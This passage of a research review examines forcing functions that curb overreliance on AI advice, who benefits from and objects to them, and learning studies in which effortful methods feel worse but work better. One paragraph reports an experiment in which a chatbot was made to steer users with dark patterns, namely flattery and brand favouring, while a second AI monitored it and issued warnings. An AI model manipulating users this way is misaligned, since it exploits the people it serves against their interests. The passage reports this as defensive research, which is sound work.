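*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports a similar result for advice from language models, the systems behind chatbots. In the experiment, 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test or estimated quantities in pictures. They answered alone first, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. The researchers varied the advice by adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain passages or leaving the answer implicit. These changes reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which also requires people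 to accept good advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly following or wrongly rejecting the advice. Because answering first is itself a forcing function and everyone did it, the experiment measured only the added effect of these changes.

A design can reduce overreliance just by making people pay less attention to the AI. To show that it improves judgment, an experiment has to find that people reject more bad advice without rejecting much more good advice. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) gave people only part of an explanation to get them to engage with the AI's reasoning. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance, but *AI Watchdog* (2026), which cites this work, describes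 the reduction as smaller than the one from full explanations. If that is right, withholding part of the explanation was no improvement.

*AI Watchdog* also reports the most direct failure of forcing in conversations with a chatbot. Its 150 participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot. At set points, the chatbot used "dark patterns", techniques such as flattery or favoring a brand that steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make. One group had no protection, two received a briefing beforehand, and two received warnings during the conversation from a second AI that monitored the chatbot. One of the briefed groups also had to do a writing exercise during the briefing, and one of the warned groups had to write a reply to each warning.

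Participants followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time without protection, 53.7% with a plain warning, and 63.0% with a warning that required a written reply. Only the plain warning was clearly better than no protection. In one decision, half of the unprotected group chose a hotel that cost more and had a lower rating than the alternative, compared with 13% of the plain-warning group. The researchers had publicly registered the prediction that warnings with a required reply would work best.

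The gap between 53.7% and 63.0% could be chance, so the result doesn't prove that writing a reply weakened the warning. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects, and nobody had to stay in the hotel. It also didn't compare how much people liked the warnings, so it tests whether forcing improves performance but not whether people object to it. Still, it shows that designers can't assume a step that works for single decisions will also work in a long conversation. *Who Does What?* (2026) goes further and cites studies in which forcing functions made people defer more to automated advice, including through alert fatigue among doctors.

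The plain warning may have worked because it alerted people to a specific problem instead of just asking them to think. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who writes for a statistics blog, suggested in 2022 that researchers use the effect of a forcing function as a baseline. That effect estimates how much of a problem goes away when people pay attention, and a more elaborate design should do better. In the meal experiment, forcing functions recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost when the advice was wrong. Either the interruptions failed to make many people pay attention, or attention alone was not enough.

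### Plans for AI writing

Office workers often have to judge several pages of AI output, which takes longer than the few seconds needed to choose an ingredient. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people spend about an hour on five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews and reorganizing the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, an AI presented a step-by-step plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

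Participants judged how ready the output was for use, completed any forcing function assigned to their group, judged the output's readiness again and wrote feedback for the AI. The researchers counted it as overreliance when participants accepted output containing an error in their feedback.

- The assumptions group picked a step in the plan and worked out what the AI had assumed, either by choosing from a list or by writing their own answer.
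- The what-if group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- The combined group did the assumptions exercise and then the what-if exercise.
- The control group clicked a button marked "Proceed".

The assumptions group overrelied least and the what-if group most, and this was the only statistically reliable difference in overreliance between groups. The paper concludes that the assumptions exercise reduced overreliance most effectively, but the difference between that exercise and the "Proceed" button was not statistically reliable. The evidence therefore supports choosing the assumptions exercise over the what-if exercise more strongly than it supports using an exercise at all.

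The paper's appendix makes the comparison with the control group harder to interpret. The main text reports that the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback. In the appendix, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, that group has the lowest accuracy, 33% compared with 52% for the control group, yet the paper describes the two analyses as consistent. The appendix exactly reverses the order of all four groups and of the tasks with and without errors. The most likely explanation is that the adjusted analysis counted right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right, in which case the assumptions exercise may have helped more than the main text can show. The paper does not settle whether this happened, and if it did not, the exercise made feedback less accurate.

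Participants in the combined group rated their exercises as more helpful than those in either single-exercise group did, but their overreliance was not reliably lower. The abstract says users found the what-if exercise more helpful, but the ratings of the two single exercises did not differ reliably.

This mismatch is the reverse of the one in the meal experiment. The combined exercise took the most steps, and people found it more mentally demanding than the assumptions exercise alone, yet they rated it best. This suggests they were not simply marking designs down for effort. They may have taken the effort as a sign that the exercise was useful. The question may also have favored the longer procedure, because it asked how much the exercise had helped them give feedback, and two exercises provide more to write about than one.

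People can also find an exercise helpful and still prefer not to do it. The online experiment cannot show whether participants would rather have skipped the exercise, because the control group had no exercise to rate.

In separate interviews, twelve people tried the assumptions exercise, the what-if exercise and the version without an exercise. Six preferred the assumptions exercise, four the what-if exercise and one the version without. When asked what they would want in everyday tools, five chose the assumptions exercise, three the what-if exercise, two both and two neither. One of those who wanted neither said that having no exercise let them "concentrate on the task without extra steps". Twelve people are too few to establish a general preference, and some may have been reluctant to tell a researcher that they would rather avoid the extra thinking. But the assumptions exercise, the most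 popular in the interviews, also had the least overreliance online.

### Confirming moves in a game

The clearest conflict between preference and performance comes from a study without AI advice. In *When Friction Helps*, Chen, Lougaris and colleagues (2026) had people play Connect Four, a game in which players take turns dropping discs into a grid to line up four. The game ran on a blockchain, a shared digital record whose entries are very hard to reverse. The board looked the same in both modes, but in one, players had to confirm each move in a pop-up window from their digital wallet, the software that signs blockchain transactions. In the other, the game submitted their moves automatically.

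The 109 players who met the study's requirements strongly preferred the automatic mode, which had no confirmations. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that they felt frustrated or annoyed averaged 4.54 with confirmations and 2.57 without. They also believed they played better without confirmations. Their agreement with that statement was 3.61 for the mode with confirmations and 5.48 for the automatic mode.

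In fact, they played worse without confirmations. In the main comparison, 39 players whose first four games followed a balanced schedule of the two modes won 21.2% of their games with confirmations and 9.5% without. If each played two games in each mode, that gap is only about nine games in total, and the opponent's difficulty adjusted to the player, so the quality of individual moves is a better measure. The researchers scored each move from 0 to 1 against the other legal moves, and the average was 0.698 with confirmations and 0.647 without. The difference in move quality was almost the same among 45 players from an earlier round with a less balanced schedule.

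In 66 cases, a player used the pop-up to cancel a move and then made a different one. The new move was better in 30 cases, equally good in 21 and worse in 15, and the average score rose from 0.616 to 0.737. Only about a third of the players did this, so canceled moves may account for just part of the difference. The pop-up also gave everyone a little more time, and expecting it may have made players more careful before they clicked.

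The AI in this study was the opponent, so the results provide no evidence about overreliance. They are relevant to approval steps for AI agents, since approval is also a pause before an action that may be hard to undo. The comparison is imperfect because the players were confirming moves they had just thought of themselves. Someone who approves an agent's purchase has to examine a choice the agent made, which takes more work and is easier to skip.

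The players' mistaken belief about their own performance probably generalizes better. People who think a confirmation step makes them play worse will see no reason to put up with it, and telling them it helps may not persuade them. These players misjudged their performance even though they had seen the results of their games. Much AI-assisted work provides less feedback than a board game, so users of AI tools may find it even harder to tell whether a step is helping.

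### Limits of short tasks and single ratings

How researchers pay participants can affect the ratings. People in the meal experiment earned a fixed $2.50 for a session that averaged 15 minutes. A 30-second wait on each of 13 meals adds six and a half minutes, so people who got that design earned noticeably less per hour, and a low rating from them might be a complaint about pay. The Connect Four players earned money for time spent playing as well as for wins, so the pop-ups cost them less, but they still found the interruptions annoying.

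A single rating can also combine several opinions. A response to "I would like to use this system frequently" reflects views of the AI, the added step and the task, so a person who has no interest in counting carbohydrates may disagree regardless of the interface. Trust ratings can also miss changes in behavior. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which features of a task changed how much people relied on an AI without a matching change in the trust they reported.

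None of these experiments let people turn the step off during their work and keep it off, and the sessions were too short for habits to form. After a month, a user might answer first without noticing the effort, or might have learned to type anything to make the AI's answer appear. The meal experiment was especially unlikely to detect the second habit, because the researchers excluded 49 people who had kept picking ingredients that were not on the plate. That was reasonable for studying how forcing affects people who are trying, but employers can't exclude the people who aren't, who are probably the most likely to rush through a required step.

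The experiments also made AI errors unusually common. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, and three of the five writing plans contained an error, so participants had frequent chances within a single session to see a forcing step help them catch an error. A worker whose AI is wrong once in a hundred cases would go through the step a hundred times for each error it might catch. Ratings from these experiments may therefore underestimate how much people would come to resent the same step at work.

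## Who benefits and who objects: analyses of individual differences

An average rating can barely change even when half the users of an AI tool welcome a required step and the other half resent it. If effort aversion explains the objections, the objectors should be people who don't enjoy thinking, but the results of the meal experiment suggest the opposite.

### The split by need for cognition

Buçinca and colleagues split their participants at the median need-for-cognition score and compared the designs within each half.

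| Measure | High scorers, AI's answer at once | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, AI's answer at once | Low scorers, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, AI wrong | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1–5) | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |
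| Trust in the AI's suggestions (1–5) | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| "I found this task difficult" (1–5) | 2.50 | 2.70 | 3.27 | 2.96 |
| "The system was complex" (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 3.11 |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs significantly improved high scorers' accuracy on both measures. Low scorers improved significantly only at finding the ingredient to remove. Yet high scorers rated these designs worse on frequent use, trust and complexity, while low scorers' ratings did not change significantly.

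Low scorers found the task harder than high scorers did (3.10 against 2.62 across both kinds of AI design), as the trait would predict, but forcing did not make it feel even harder for them. If people rejected forcing because they disliked thinking, low scorers should have found the task harder with it.

Perhaps the high scorers were already thinking about the meals, so a button or a thirty-second wait took up their time without helping them. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which high scorers, offered several ways to do a task, tended to choose the one that took less manual effort but more thought. A wait or an extra click adds time or manual effort without giving such people more to think about. The high scorers' ratings fit this explanation fairly well, since they found the forcing designs more complex but not significantly more difficult.

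Another possibility is that some low scorers were paying little attention and so rated every interface about the same. On meals where the AI was wrong and its answer appeared at once, they chose a wrong ingredient other than the AI's 38% of the time, compared with 16% for high scorers. Low scorers also followed the AI's errors less often, which inattention explains better than skepticism, because they found the right ingredient no more often than high scorers did. Enjoying thought did not protect people from wrong advice that appeared at once.

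A less likely explanation for high scorers' low ratings is that they had noticed more of the AI's mistakes. With forcing, they found the right ingredient only slightly more often than low scorers (29% against 26%).

### Does the split show a difference between people?

According to the abstract of the meal experiment, people higher in need for cognition benefited more from forcing. The evidence is separate tests in each half of the sample, but a significant result in one half and a non-significant result in the other do not establish that the halves differ. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 6 points in men and 4 in women, each with a margin of error of 5. The effect is significant only in men, but the difference between men and women is 2 points with a margin of about 7, too uncertain to show that the drug works better in men.

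The right test is an interaction test, which asks whether the effect of the design changes with the trait. Buçinca and colleagues report no such test, but their published figures allow a rough one. They give a test statistic, F, for each comparison of two designs, and F is the square of the difference divided by its standard error. So, for each half of the sample,

standard error of the change = size of the change / √F

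and, because the halves contain different people,

standard error of the gap = √(standard error for high scorers² + standard error for low scorers²)

For the statement about frequent use, the two standard errors are 0.31 / √4.63 = 0.144 and 0.13 / √0.60 = 0.168. The standard error of the gap is therefore 0.221, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.221 = 0.43.

| Measure | Change with forcing, high scorers | Change with forcing, low scorers | Gap | Margin of error |
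|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | +21 points | +17 points | 4 points | ±15 points |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, AI wrong | +9 points | +3 points | 6 points | ±8 points |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | −20 points | −13 points | 7 points | ±21 points |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | −0.31 | +0.13 | 0.44 | ±0.43 |

The evidence for unequal benefit is weak. All three performance gaps are smaller than their margins of error, and high and low scorers improved by nearly the same amount at finding the right ingredient. The evidence for unequal dislike is somewhat stronger, since the gap in preference just exceeds its margin of error. But the inputs to that comparison are rounded, and the gaps in the difficulty and complexity ratings do not exceed their margins. High scorers may well object more, but the evidence is too weak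 to justify designing a product on that assumption.

Splitting at the median also causes problems. *Survey on Individual Differences in Visualization* (2020) notes that the questionnaire places people along a continuum. A median split puts two people with nearly equal scores in opposite groups, and it treats someone just above the median the same as the highest scorer in the sample. The median also depends on the sample, so a "low" scorer among university students could be a "high" scorer among online workers.

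Reliably testing whether a design affects two groups differently requires a large sample. If each group is half the sample, the standard error of the difference between their effects is about twice that of the overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes about four times as many people. The meal experiment would need roughly 800 participants instead of 199. Samples of that size are feasible online. *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025) describes an experiment with 810 people on whether their usual way of making decisions predicts how they use ChatGPT's advice.

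### Later evidence on need for cognition

At least one study has directly tested whether need for cognition changed the effect of explanations on overreliance, though not the effect of forcing. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no evidence that it did in their hard mazes, according to *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025). Cau and Spano suspect that the mazes were so hard that nearly everyone relied on the AI, which would have left little room for personality to matter.

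In their own experiment, 288 online participants accepted or rejected eight loan applications, most of them with help from an AI that was right on five. Among people who saw explanations, high and low scorers did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = .78) or in how difficult they found the task (p = .47). The accuracy results are compatible with a difference of at most about six percentage points in either direction. In the meal experiment, by contrast, high scorers chose both ingredients correctly on 44% of meals and low scorers on 23%. The trait evidently matters much more in some tasks than in others.

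High and low scorers both ranked the applicant's details first, the explanation second and the AI's prediction and confidence figure third. Cau and Spano had also predicted that low scorers would instead rely on the AI's prediction and confidence figure and rank the explanation last.

Cau and Spano think the groups in the loan task may have looked alike because no interface forced users to do anything. They point to two studies of music recommendations. When users had to open the explanations themselves, low scorers became more confident in their playlists and high scorers less so. When the explanations were always visible, the trait made no difference. On this view, personality matters mainly when a design requires the user to act. Cau and Spano acknowledge an exception, a nutrition experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people saw an explanation without a recommendation, and high scorers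 learned more from it than low scorers. Comparing results across studies is also weak evidence of an interaction, because the studies differ in much besides whether users had to act.

The 2025 experiments with partial explanations, by de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, did involve forcing. De Jong later wrote in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) that need for cognition had effects in them similar to those in the meal experiment. This second result in the same direction makes a real difference more plausible, although de Jong gives no figure for its size.

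De Jong also reports, more usefully for designers, that participants engaged with the forcing when they felt able to work out the problem alone and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. The same person could therefore work through an easy network but rely on the AI for a hard one. This fits the cost-benefit account of checking and suggests that forcing may have the least effect on the hardest cases. Deferring to the AI on those cases may still be sensible if it is much better at them, but people can misjudge their own ability.

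In the writing-plan experiment, Ghosh and colleagues measured need for cognition with six items and actively open-minded thinking, a readiness to weigh evidence against one's own view, with 13. People with higher open-mindedness scores were less likely to change their judgment of the AI's output after the exercise (odds ratio 0.60). Someone with a 30% chance of changing their judgment would have about a 20% chance if they scored one step higher on the scale used in the analysis. People more familiar with generative AI were also less likely to change their judgment (odds ratio 0.70, p = .048).

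Open-minded people changed their minds less, which seems odd. They may have read the plan carefully before giving their first rating and had nothing to correct. Ghosh and colleagues counted any change as a revision, whether or not it improved the judgment, so a low rate could reflect either good first judgments or stubbornness.

The accuracy results can't show which it was. Higher open-mindedness was associated with lower accuracy, and higher need for cognition with slightly higher accuracy, but these figures come from the adjusted analysis, in which right and wrong answers seem to have been swapped. If they were, both associations are reversed. The analysis also used the traits to adjust for differences between participants, so it can show who revises more in general, but not whether the exercise helped some kinds of people more than others.

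### Expertise

Almost everything known about forcing and AI advice comes from studies of people without special knowledge of the task. Buçinca and colleagues chose meals because laypeople can judge them, and participants in the loan study rated their experience of loan approval at an average of 1.83 out of 5. A bank's loan officers might behave quite differently.

Expertise is not a reason to exempt someone from a forcing step, because experts also make the kind of mistake that forcing is meant to prevent. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite surveys that put diagnostic error in medicine at around 10–15%, with three quarters of the errors due to cognitive factors. Buçinca and colleagues add that diagnostic errors often come from bias or from combining information badly rather than from missing knowledge.

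De Jong argues that withholding a system's suggestion can benefit novices, who get to practice, while experts who can evaluate the advice directly may find the delay tedious. Professionals may ignore steps they consider unnecessary. De Jong also sees a threat to professionals' autonomy in prompts that imply doubt about their competence. These claims rest on argument rather than measurement, but they are specific enough to examine.

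The complaint about redundancy can be put in terms of the earlier inequality for when checking pays. A forcing step changes the outcome only in cases the user would not have examined anyway. If u is the share of cases the user examines unprompted, the step is worthwhile when

p × q × S × (1 − u) > c

where p, q, S and c mean the same as before. Take an invented insurance office where the AI is wrong on 10% of claims, an uncaught error wastes 60 minutes, and the step takes two minutes.

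| User | Catches errors when looking (q) | Examines unprompted (u) | Minutes saved per claim | Worth two minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | 60% | 20% | 2.9 | yes |
| Careful expert | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | no |
| Hurried expert | 90% | 40% | 3.2 | yes |

The careful expert is right to call the step redundant. The hurried expert would benefit from it more than the trainee, because a prompt to look helps most when the person can recognize the problem. Both experts might make the same complaint, and the hurried one may sincerely believe that they check most claims, so an employer can't tell them apart by asking. The employer would get better evidence by deliberately placing errors in the AI's output and recording how often each expert catches them.

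Experts can also rely too little on AI advice. De Jong cites a randomized study by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model outperformed them. One reading is that the physicians gave good advice too little weight. A step that strengthens experts' confidence in their own first answer could make this worse, and the harm would be greater with a stronger AI.

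To find out whether professionals benefit less or object more, researchers would have to give the same step to novices and professionals in the same field and test the difference between the two groups. Without that comparison, the prediction that experts will find the prompt tedious is reasonable but rests on little more than common sense.

### Familiarity with AI

Knowing a subject is different from knowing AI tools. A senior cardiologist may never have used a chatbot, while a first-year student who uses one every day may be unable to spot a wrong diagnosis. Subject knowledge helps people recognize an error. Experience with AI might teach them how often to expect one, but only if they later learn of the errors they missed.

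The best evidence here on familiarity comes from *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 299 STEM students at five North American universities. Students reported how much they trusted and used generative AI in coursework, and how much they reflected on their own understanding, wanted to know why things work, and questioned claims. Those who trusted AI more used it more, and those who used it more reported less of all three habits. The association was strongest for reflection, which was 0.66 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in use.

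Experience did not seem to help. The link between AI use and the thinking habits did not differ significantly in strength by students' prior experience with generative AI, or by whether they were in the earlier or later years of their studies. Students who enjoyed technology, felt confident with computers and tolerated risk used AI more, and through that use they reported less engagement, though a teacher might expect them to need the least supervision.

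The group comparison detected no difference in the links between students with different levels of experience. Choudhuri and colleagues take this as confirmation that the links are the same whatever a student's experience, which goes too far because a difference could exist without being detected. The result does count against a confident claim that people grow out of overreliance as they get used to the tools.

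The survey has other weaknesses. All the answers came from one questionnaire at one time, so a dislike of reflection may have led students to use AI, rather than the reverse. The students described their own habits, and heavy users of AI may judge themselves more harshly or more honestly than others do. Several of the published confidence intervals do not contain the estimates they accompany, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Nobody in the survey used an interface with added friction, so the results suggest which students might need a judgment-preserving design, but not which students would benefit from one or tolerate it.

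Individual cases cannot replace this missing evidence. In a 2026 design study, a participant who copied AI text verbatim rejected friction. To show that the people who most need friction tend to refuse it, researchers would have to know how many others who copy AI text accept it and how many careful writers also reject it. The copying itself may have been harmless if the text was good enough for its purpose. In the meal experiment, the people who seemed to object were those who liked to think.

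### Unequal benefit and the problem of judging users

Buçinca and colleagues split their sample because they were worried about intervention-generated inequality, which arises when a measure helps people who are already better off more than it helps others. This can widen the gap even if everyone gains. The researchers regarded high scorers as the advantaged group because such people tend to seek out more information, process it more deeply and get more from complex software.

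The figures give only weak reason to worry about forcing. On meals where the AI was wrong, high scorers were one percentage point behind low scorers at finding the right ingredient without forcing, and three points ahead with it. When the replacement also had to be right, they went from one point behind to five ahead. Both shifts could be due to chance. Across all meals, neither half did significantly better with forcing than without it.

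Even if cognitive forcing did widen the gap between groups, that would not be a decisive objection to it. If it helped the weaker group catch more of the errors that hurt patients or customers, it would be wrong to withhold it just to keep the groups level. The objection is stronger if one group gains while the other loses time and accuracy. Designers therefore need to know how forcing affects each group, as well as how it affects the gap between them.

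Buçinca and colleagues suggest fitting the design to the person. Because low scorers did not rate forcing lower, stricter steps might help them more and still be acceptable to them. But these participants only had to click, give a first answer or wait thirty seconds, for a dozen meals, so it is unclear whether they would accept stricter steps every day. Choudhuri and colleagues would instead aim demanding prompts at enthusiastic and confident users of technology. A student who loves both hard problems and new gadgets would therefore get lighter steps under the first proposal but more demanding prompts under the second.

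Any scheme of this kind has to classify its users. A short personality questionnaire misclassifies many people who score near the middle. Because it measures enjoyment rather than ability, a competent accountant who doesn't enjoy puzzles could face more obstacles than a careless colleague who does. People would also quickly learn that they can avoid the pop-ups by claiming to enjoy complex problems. At work, managers might be able to see the setting and could take it as a measure of someone's ability.

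Measuring competence directly would be more relevant than measuring personality, but de Jong points out that a system which assesses its users takes away some of their control over their own development. It can also misjudge them, holding back experienced people or leaving learners without support. De Jong leaves open whether the system, the employer or the professionals themselves should decide who gets the extra steps. Letting professionals decide avoids insulting them, but it relies on them knowing when they need to be slowed down, and the hurried expert in the insurance office would probably decline the extra steps.

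## Learning studies: when the better method feels worse

Letting people decide when to slow down works only if they can tell when effort is helping them, and students often can't. Psychologists have compared how much students learn from a study method with how much they think they learn. In several careful experiments, students preferred the method that taught them less. These experiments are the best reason to suspect that users who give a demanding interface a low rating are misjudging it.

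In 1994, the psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the idea of a desirable difficulty, a study condition that feels harder and slows practice but improves later retention or transfer (applying what one has learned to new problems).

### Mixed practice and self-testing

In *Learning Concepts and Categories*, Kornell and Bjork (2008) tested how people best learn to recognize a painter's style. They showed 120 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, 72 landscapes, six by each of 12 mostly little-known artists. Each painting appeared for three seconds with the artist's name underneath. For half of the artists, all six paintings came in a row (blocked practice). The other six artists' paintings were mixed together, with one by each artist in every set of six. The students then saw new paintings by the same 12 artists and picked each artist's name from a list.

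On the first 12 test paintings, students named the artist correctly 61% of the time after mixed practice and 35% after blocked practice. The researchers had expected the opposite, because blocked practice makes it easier to notice what an artist's works have in common. Mixing may help because seeing different artists' works side by side draws attention to how they differ.

Mixed practice produced better results for 78% of the students. Yet 78% said afterwards that blocked practice had helped them at least as much, even though the test had told them after every answer whether they were right. Kornell and Bjork suspected that the students had forgotten which artists they had studied in which way, and checked this with 28 of them. For the artists in blocked practice, these students remembered the method correctly 55% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing. They could not connect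 their results to the methods, so they probably judged the methods by how easy the studying had felt.

Self-testing produces a similar error. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) gave 180 students at Washington University a short passage about the sun or sea otters. One group read it for four periods. Another read it for three periods and then wrote down everything they could remember. A third read it for one period and wrote from memory in the other three, with no feedback. All the students then predicted, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well they would remember the passage in a week. Half took the final test after five minutes and the rest after a week.

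| | Reading only | Three periods of reading, one of recall | One period of reading, three of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of times they read the passage | 14.2 | 10.3 | 3.4 |
| Predicted memory after a week (1–7) | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Share recalled after five minutes | 83% | 78% | 71% |
| Share recalled after a week | 40% | 56% | 61% |

The students who only read were the most confident and remembered the least after a week. Their confidence would have been justified if they had been tested five minutes later. They seem to have based it on how well they knew the passage at the time, which was a poor guide to what they would remember a week later.

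The students who tested themselves three times worked for 35 minutes and those who only read worked for 20, because recall periods lasted ten minutes and reading periods five. But the extra time does not explain the benefit. In an earlier experiment with 120 students, Roediger and Karpicke made both kinds of period seven minutes long, and a week later students still recalled more of a passage they had tested themselves on than of one they had reread (56% against 42%).

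Students who tested themselves three times rated the passage 4.6 out of 7 for interest, compared with 3.8 among those who only read. People can underestimate how much an effortful method helps them without finding the work dull. Researchers surveying users of an AI tool would miss this distinction if they asked only whether a step is helpful.

### The physics experiment

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that measured both in 149 students across two runs of an introductory physics course at Harvard. In the twelfth week of each run, the researchers randomly divided the class between two rooms for two meetings. In the first meeting, on forces in balance, one room had a lecture and the other had active learning, in which students work on problems during class. In the second, on fluids, the rooms swapped methods,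 so every student experienced both.

The lecture and the active class used the same slides, handouts, problems and solutions. In the lecture, the instructor solved each problem while students filled in the answers on their handouts. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked around asking questions and helping, and then they received the same solution. This difference is similar to the one in the meal experiment between seeing the AI's answer at once and giving one's own answer first.

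At the end of each meeting, students filled in a short survey and then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. The researcher who wrote the tests had not seen the slides or handouts. After active classes, students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test but 0.56 lower on a measure of how much they felt they had learned, based mainly on the statement "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". If scores follow a bell curve, the first difference would move a student from the middle of the group to ahead of about 68% of it, and the second would move the student to ahead of only about 29%. Students also expressed a stronger wish to have all their physics classes taught as lectures.

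Students clearly performed better with the method they liked less, but the finding has limits. Each student had only one class of each kind, so the ratings record a first reaction. The test came minutes after the class, so it did not measure retention. Students also gave their ratings before the test, so they could not take their scores into account.

Deslauriers and colleagues later interviewed 17 of the students. Fifteen found the active class disjointed compared with the lecture, 14 mentioned frustration and confusion, and 10 worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. All but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. None complained about working in groups, although teachers often assume that students dislike it.

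The researchers think that the lecture's smooth flow misled students. Students who agreed that "the instructor was effective at teaching" felt they had learned more, and once the researchers controlled for this rating, the type of class made no difference to how much students felt they had learned. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a student who enjoyed a class might well say both that the instructor was effective and that they had learned a lot. The researchers did check in interviews that students took "effective" to mean clear, organized and smooth.

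### Telling students about the illusion

If students misjudge a method because they misread their own effort, explaining the mistake might correct it. Deslauriers and colleagues tried this in a physics course that used active learning throughout. Near the start of the semester, the instructor gave a 20-minute talk on the evidence for active learning, which included the experiment's finding that students learned more from it but felt they had learned less. At the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their feelings about its effectiveness had significantly improved, and 75% said the talk had helped them feel more favorably towards it.

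The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many students would have changed their minds without the talk. A semester of active classes might have persuaded them on its own, and students may answer generously when asked in their own course whether the instructor's talk helped. After the interviews, 14 of the 17 students said that seeing the results would change how they study, but the researchers did not check whether it did.

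Deslauriers and colleagues also recommend giving an early exam so that students can see how much they are learning. The painting experiment suggests that this may not be enough, because its students took a test with immediate feedback and still preferred blocked practice. Similarly, the Connect Four players saw the results of their games and still believed that confirmation pop-ups hurt their play. A result can correct people's opinion of a method only if they can see which method produced it. An AI tool might need to report, for example, that a user's accuracy was 82% when they answered first and 74% when they didn't.

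Not all students have this illusion. In a randomized comparison of lectures and active classes, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* found that students felt they learned more in the active class. These students had already finished a bachelor's degree and a year of medical school, and the paper suggests that advanced learners may be better at judging their own learning. The physics results are consistent with this, since feelings and test scores matched better among students who knew more physics beforehand. But a survey of ordinary courses, *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, found a pattern consistent with the Harvard result. In classes with a lot of group activity, 67.5% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. Students weren't randomly assigned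 to these classes, so the classes may have differed in other ways.

### Why effort looks like failure

Kirk-Johnson, Galla and Fraundorf (2019), in *Perceiving effort as poor learning*, propose that when a method takes a lot of effort, learners assume they are learning little and choose an easier one next time. They call this the misinterpreted-effort hypothesis. In one of their four studies, people who chose the more effortful method remembered more in the long run, contrary to what participants had judged.

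Students can reasonably take effort as a sign that something is wrong, since a French text that exhausts them may be too hard. But they are mistaken when the effort comes from the process that produces the learning, such as recalling a half-forgotten fact.

Paul Kirschner, an educational psychologist, explains the same findings differently. Stephen Downes reports on an education blog that Kirschner thinks students are calculating rather than mistaken and want the most benefit for the least effort. The card-deck experiments measured this general aversion to effort. Telling mistaken students that self-testing works should change how they study, but calculating students will agree and keep rereading unless the exam makes self-testing worth the effort. Many students do recognize effective methods from descriptions and still don't use them, which supports Kirschner's explanation. But calculating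 students who knew the facts would not have predicted that they would remember more from rereading, so calculation can't fully explain the findings.

Habit probably matters too. The Learning Research and Development Center (2022) at the University of Pittsburgh notes that blocked practice feels familiar to most learners because teachers usually arrange lessons that way. Similarly, users of AI tools are used to getting immediate answers because most chatbots give them.

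### When difficulty is not desirable

A method isn't necessarily good because people find it hard. To show this, Kornell and Bjork designed a task in which 20 students had to find and remember the one word that completes a set of phrases, such as "fire" for "_____ cracker", "_____ wood" and "_____ truck". Students later remembered 34% of the words when the phrases of each set came in a row, but only 22% when phrases from different sets were mixed, because they could hardly solve the mixed puzzles and so had few words to remember. The paper also cites a 1956 experiment by Kurtz and Hovland, in which blocked practice (studying one category at a time) worked better when the categories were simple drawings that were easy to tell apart.

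Difficulty can also make learning less pleasant without improving it. Deslauriers and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a five-minute video of a lecturer who either spoke fluently or spoke unclearly and avoided eye contact. Those who saw the unclear speaker expected to remember less, but both groups remembered the same amount.

A difficulty probably helps only if people can overcome it reasonably often and the effort exercises something they will need later. Roediger and Karpicke suspect that self-testing works best soon after studying, when people can still recall a good deal. Students in their study recalled about 70% of the passage on their first attempt.

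Judgment-preserving designs can fail in two ways. Asking for a first answer does little for a user who doesn't know where to start, and making users wait with nothing to do gives them no practice.

### Chatbots and tutors in a Turkish school

The same gap between performance now and learning later appears with AI. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Teachers first reviewed a math topic, and then each classroom practiced in one of three randomly assigned ways. One group used an open chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used a guarded tutor, built on the same model with teachers' input and instructed to offer hints instead of answers. The control group used only its usual materials, such as the textbook. Students then took a test without AI. The trial covered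 four topics, with a 90-minute practice session for each.

During practice, students with the open chatbot solved 48% more problems than the control group, and those with the guarded tutor solved 127% more, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. On the later test, the open-chatbot group scored 17% worse than the control group. The guarded-tutor group scored about the same as the control group, so the hints avoided the harm, but the extra success in practice produced no extra learning.

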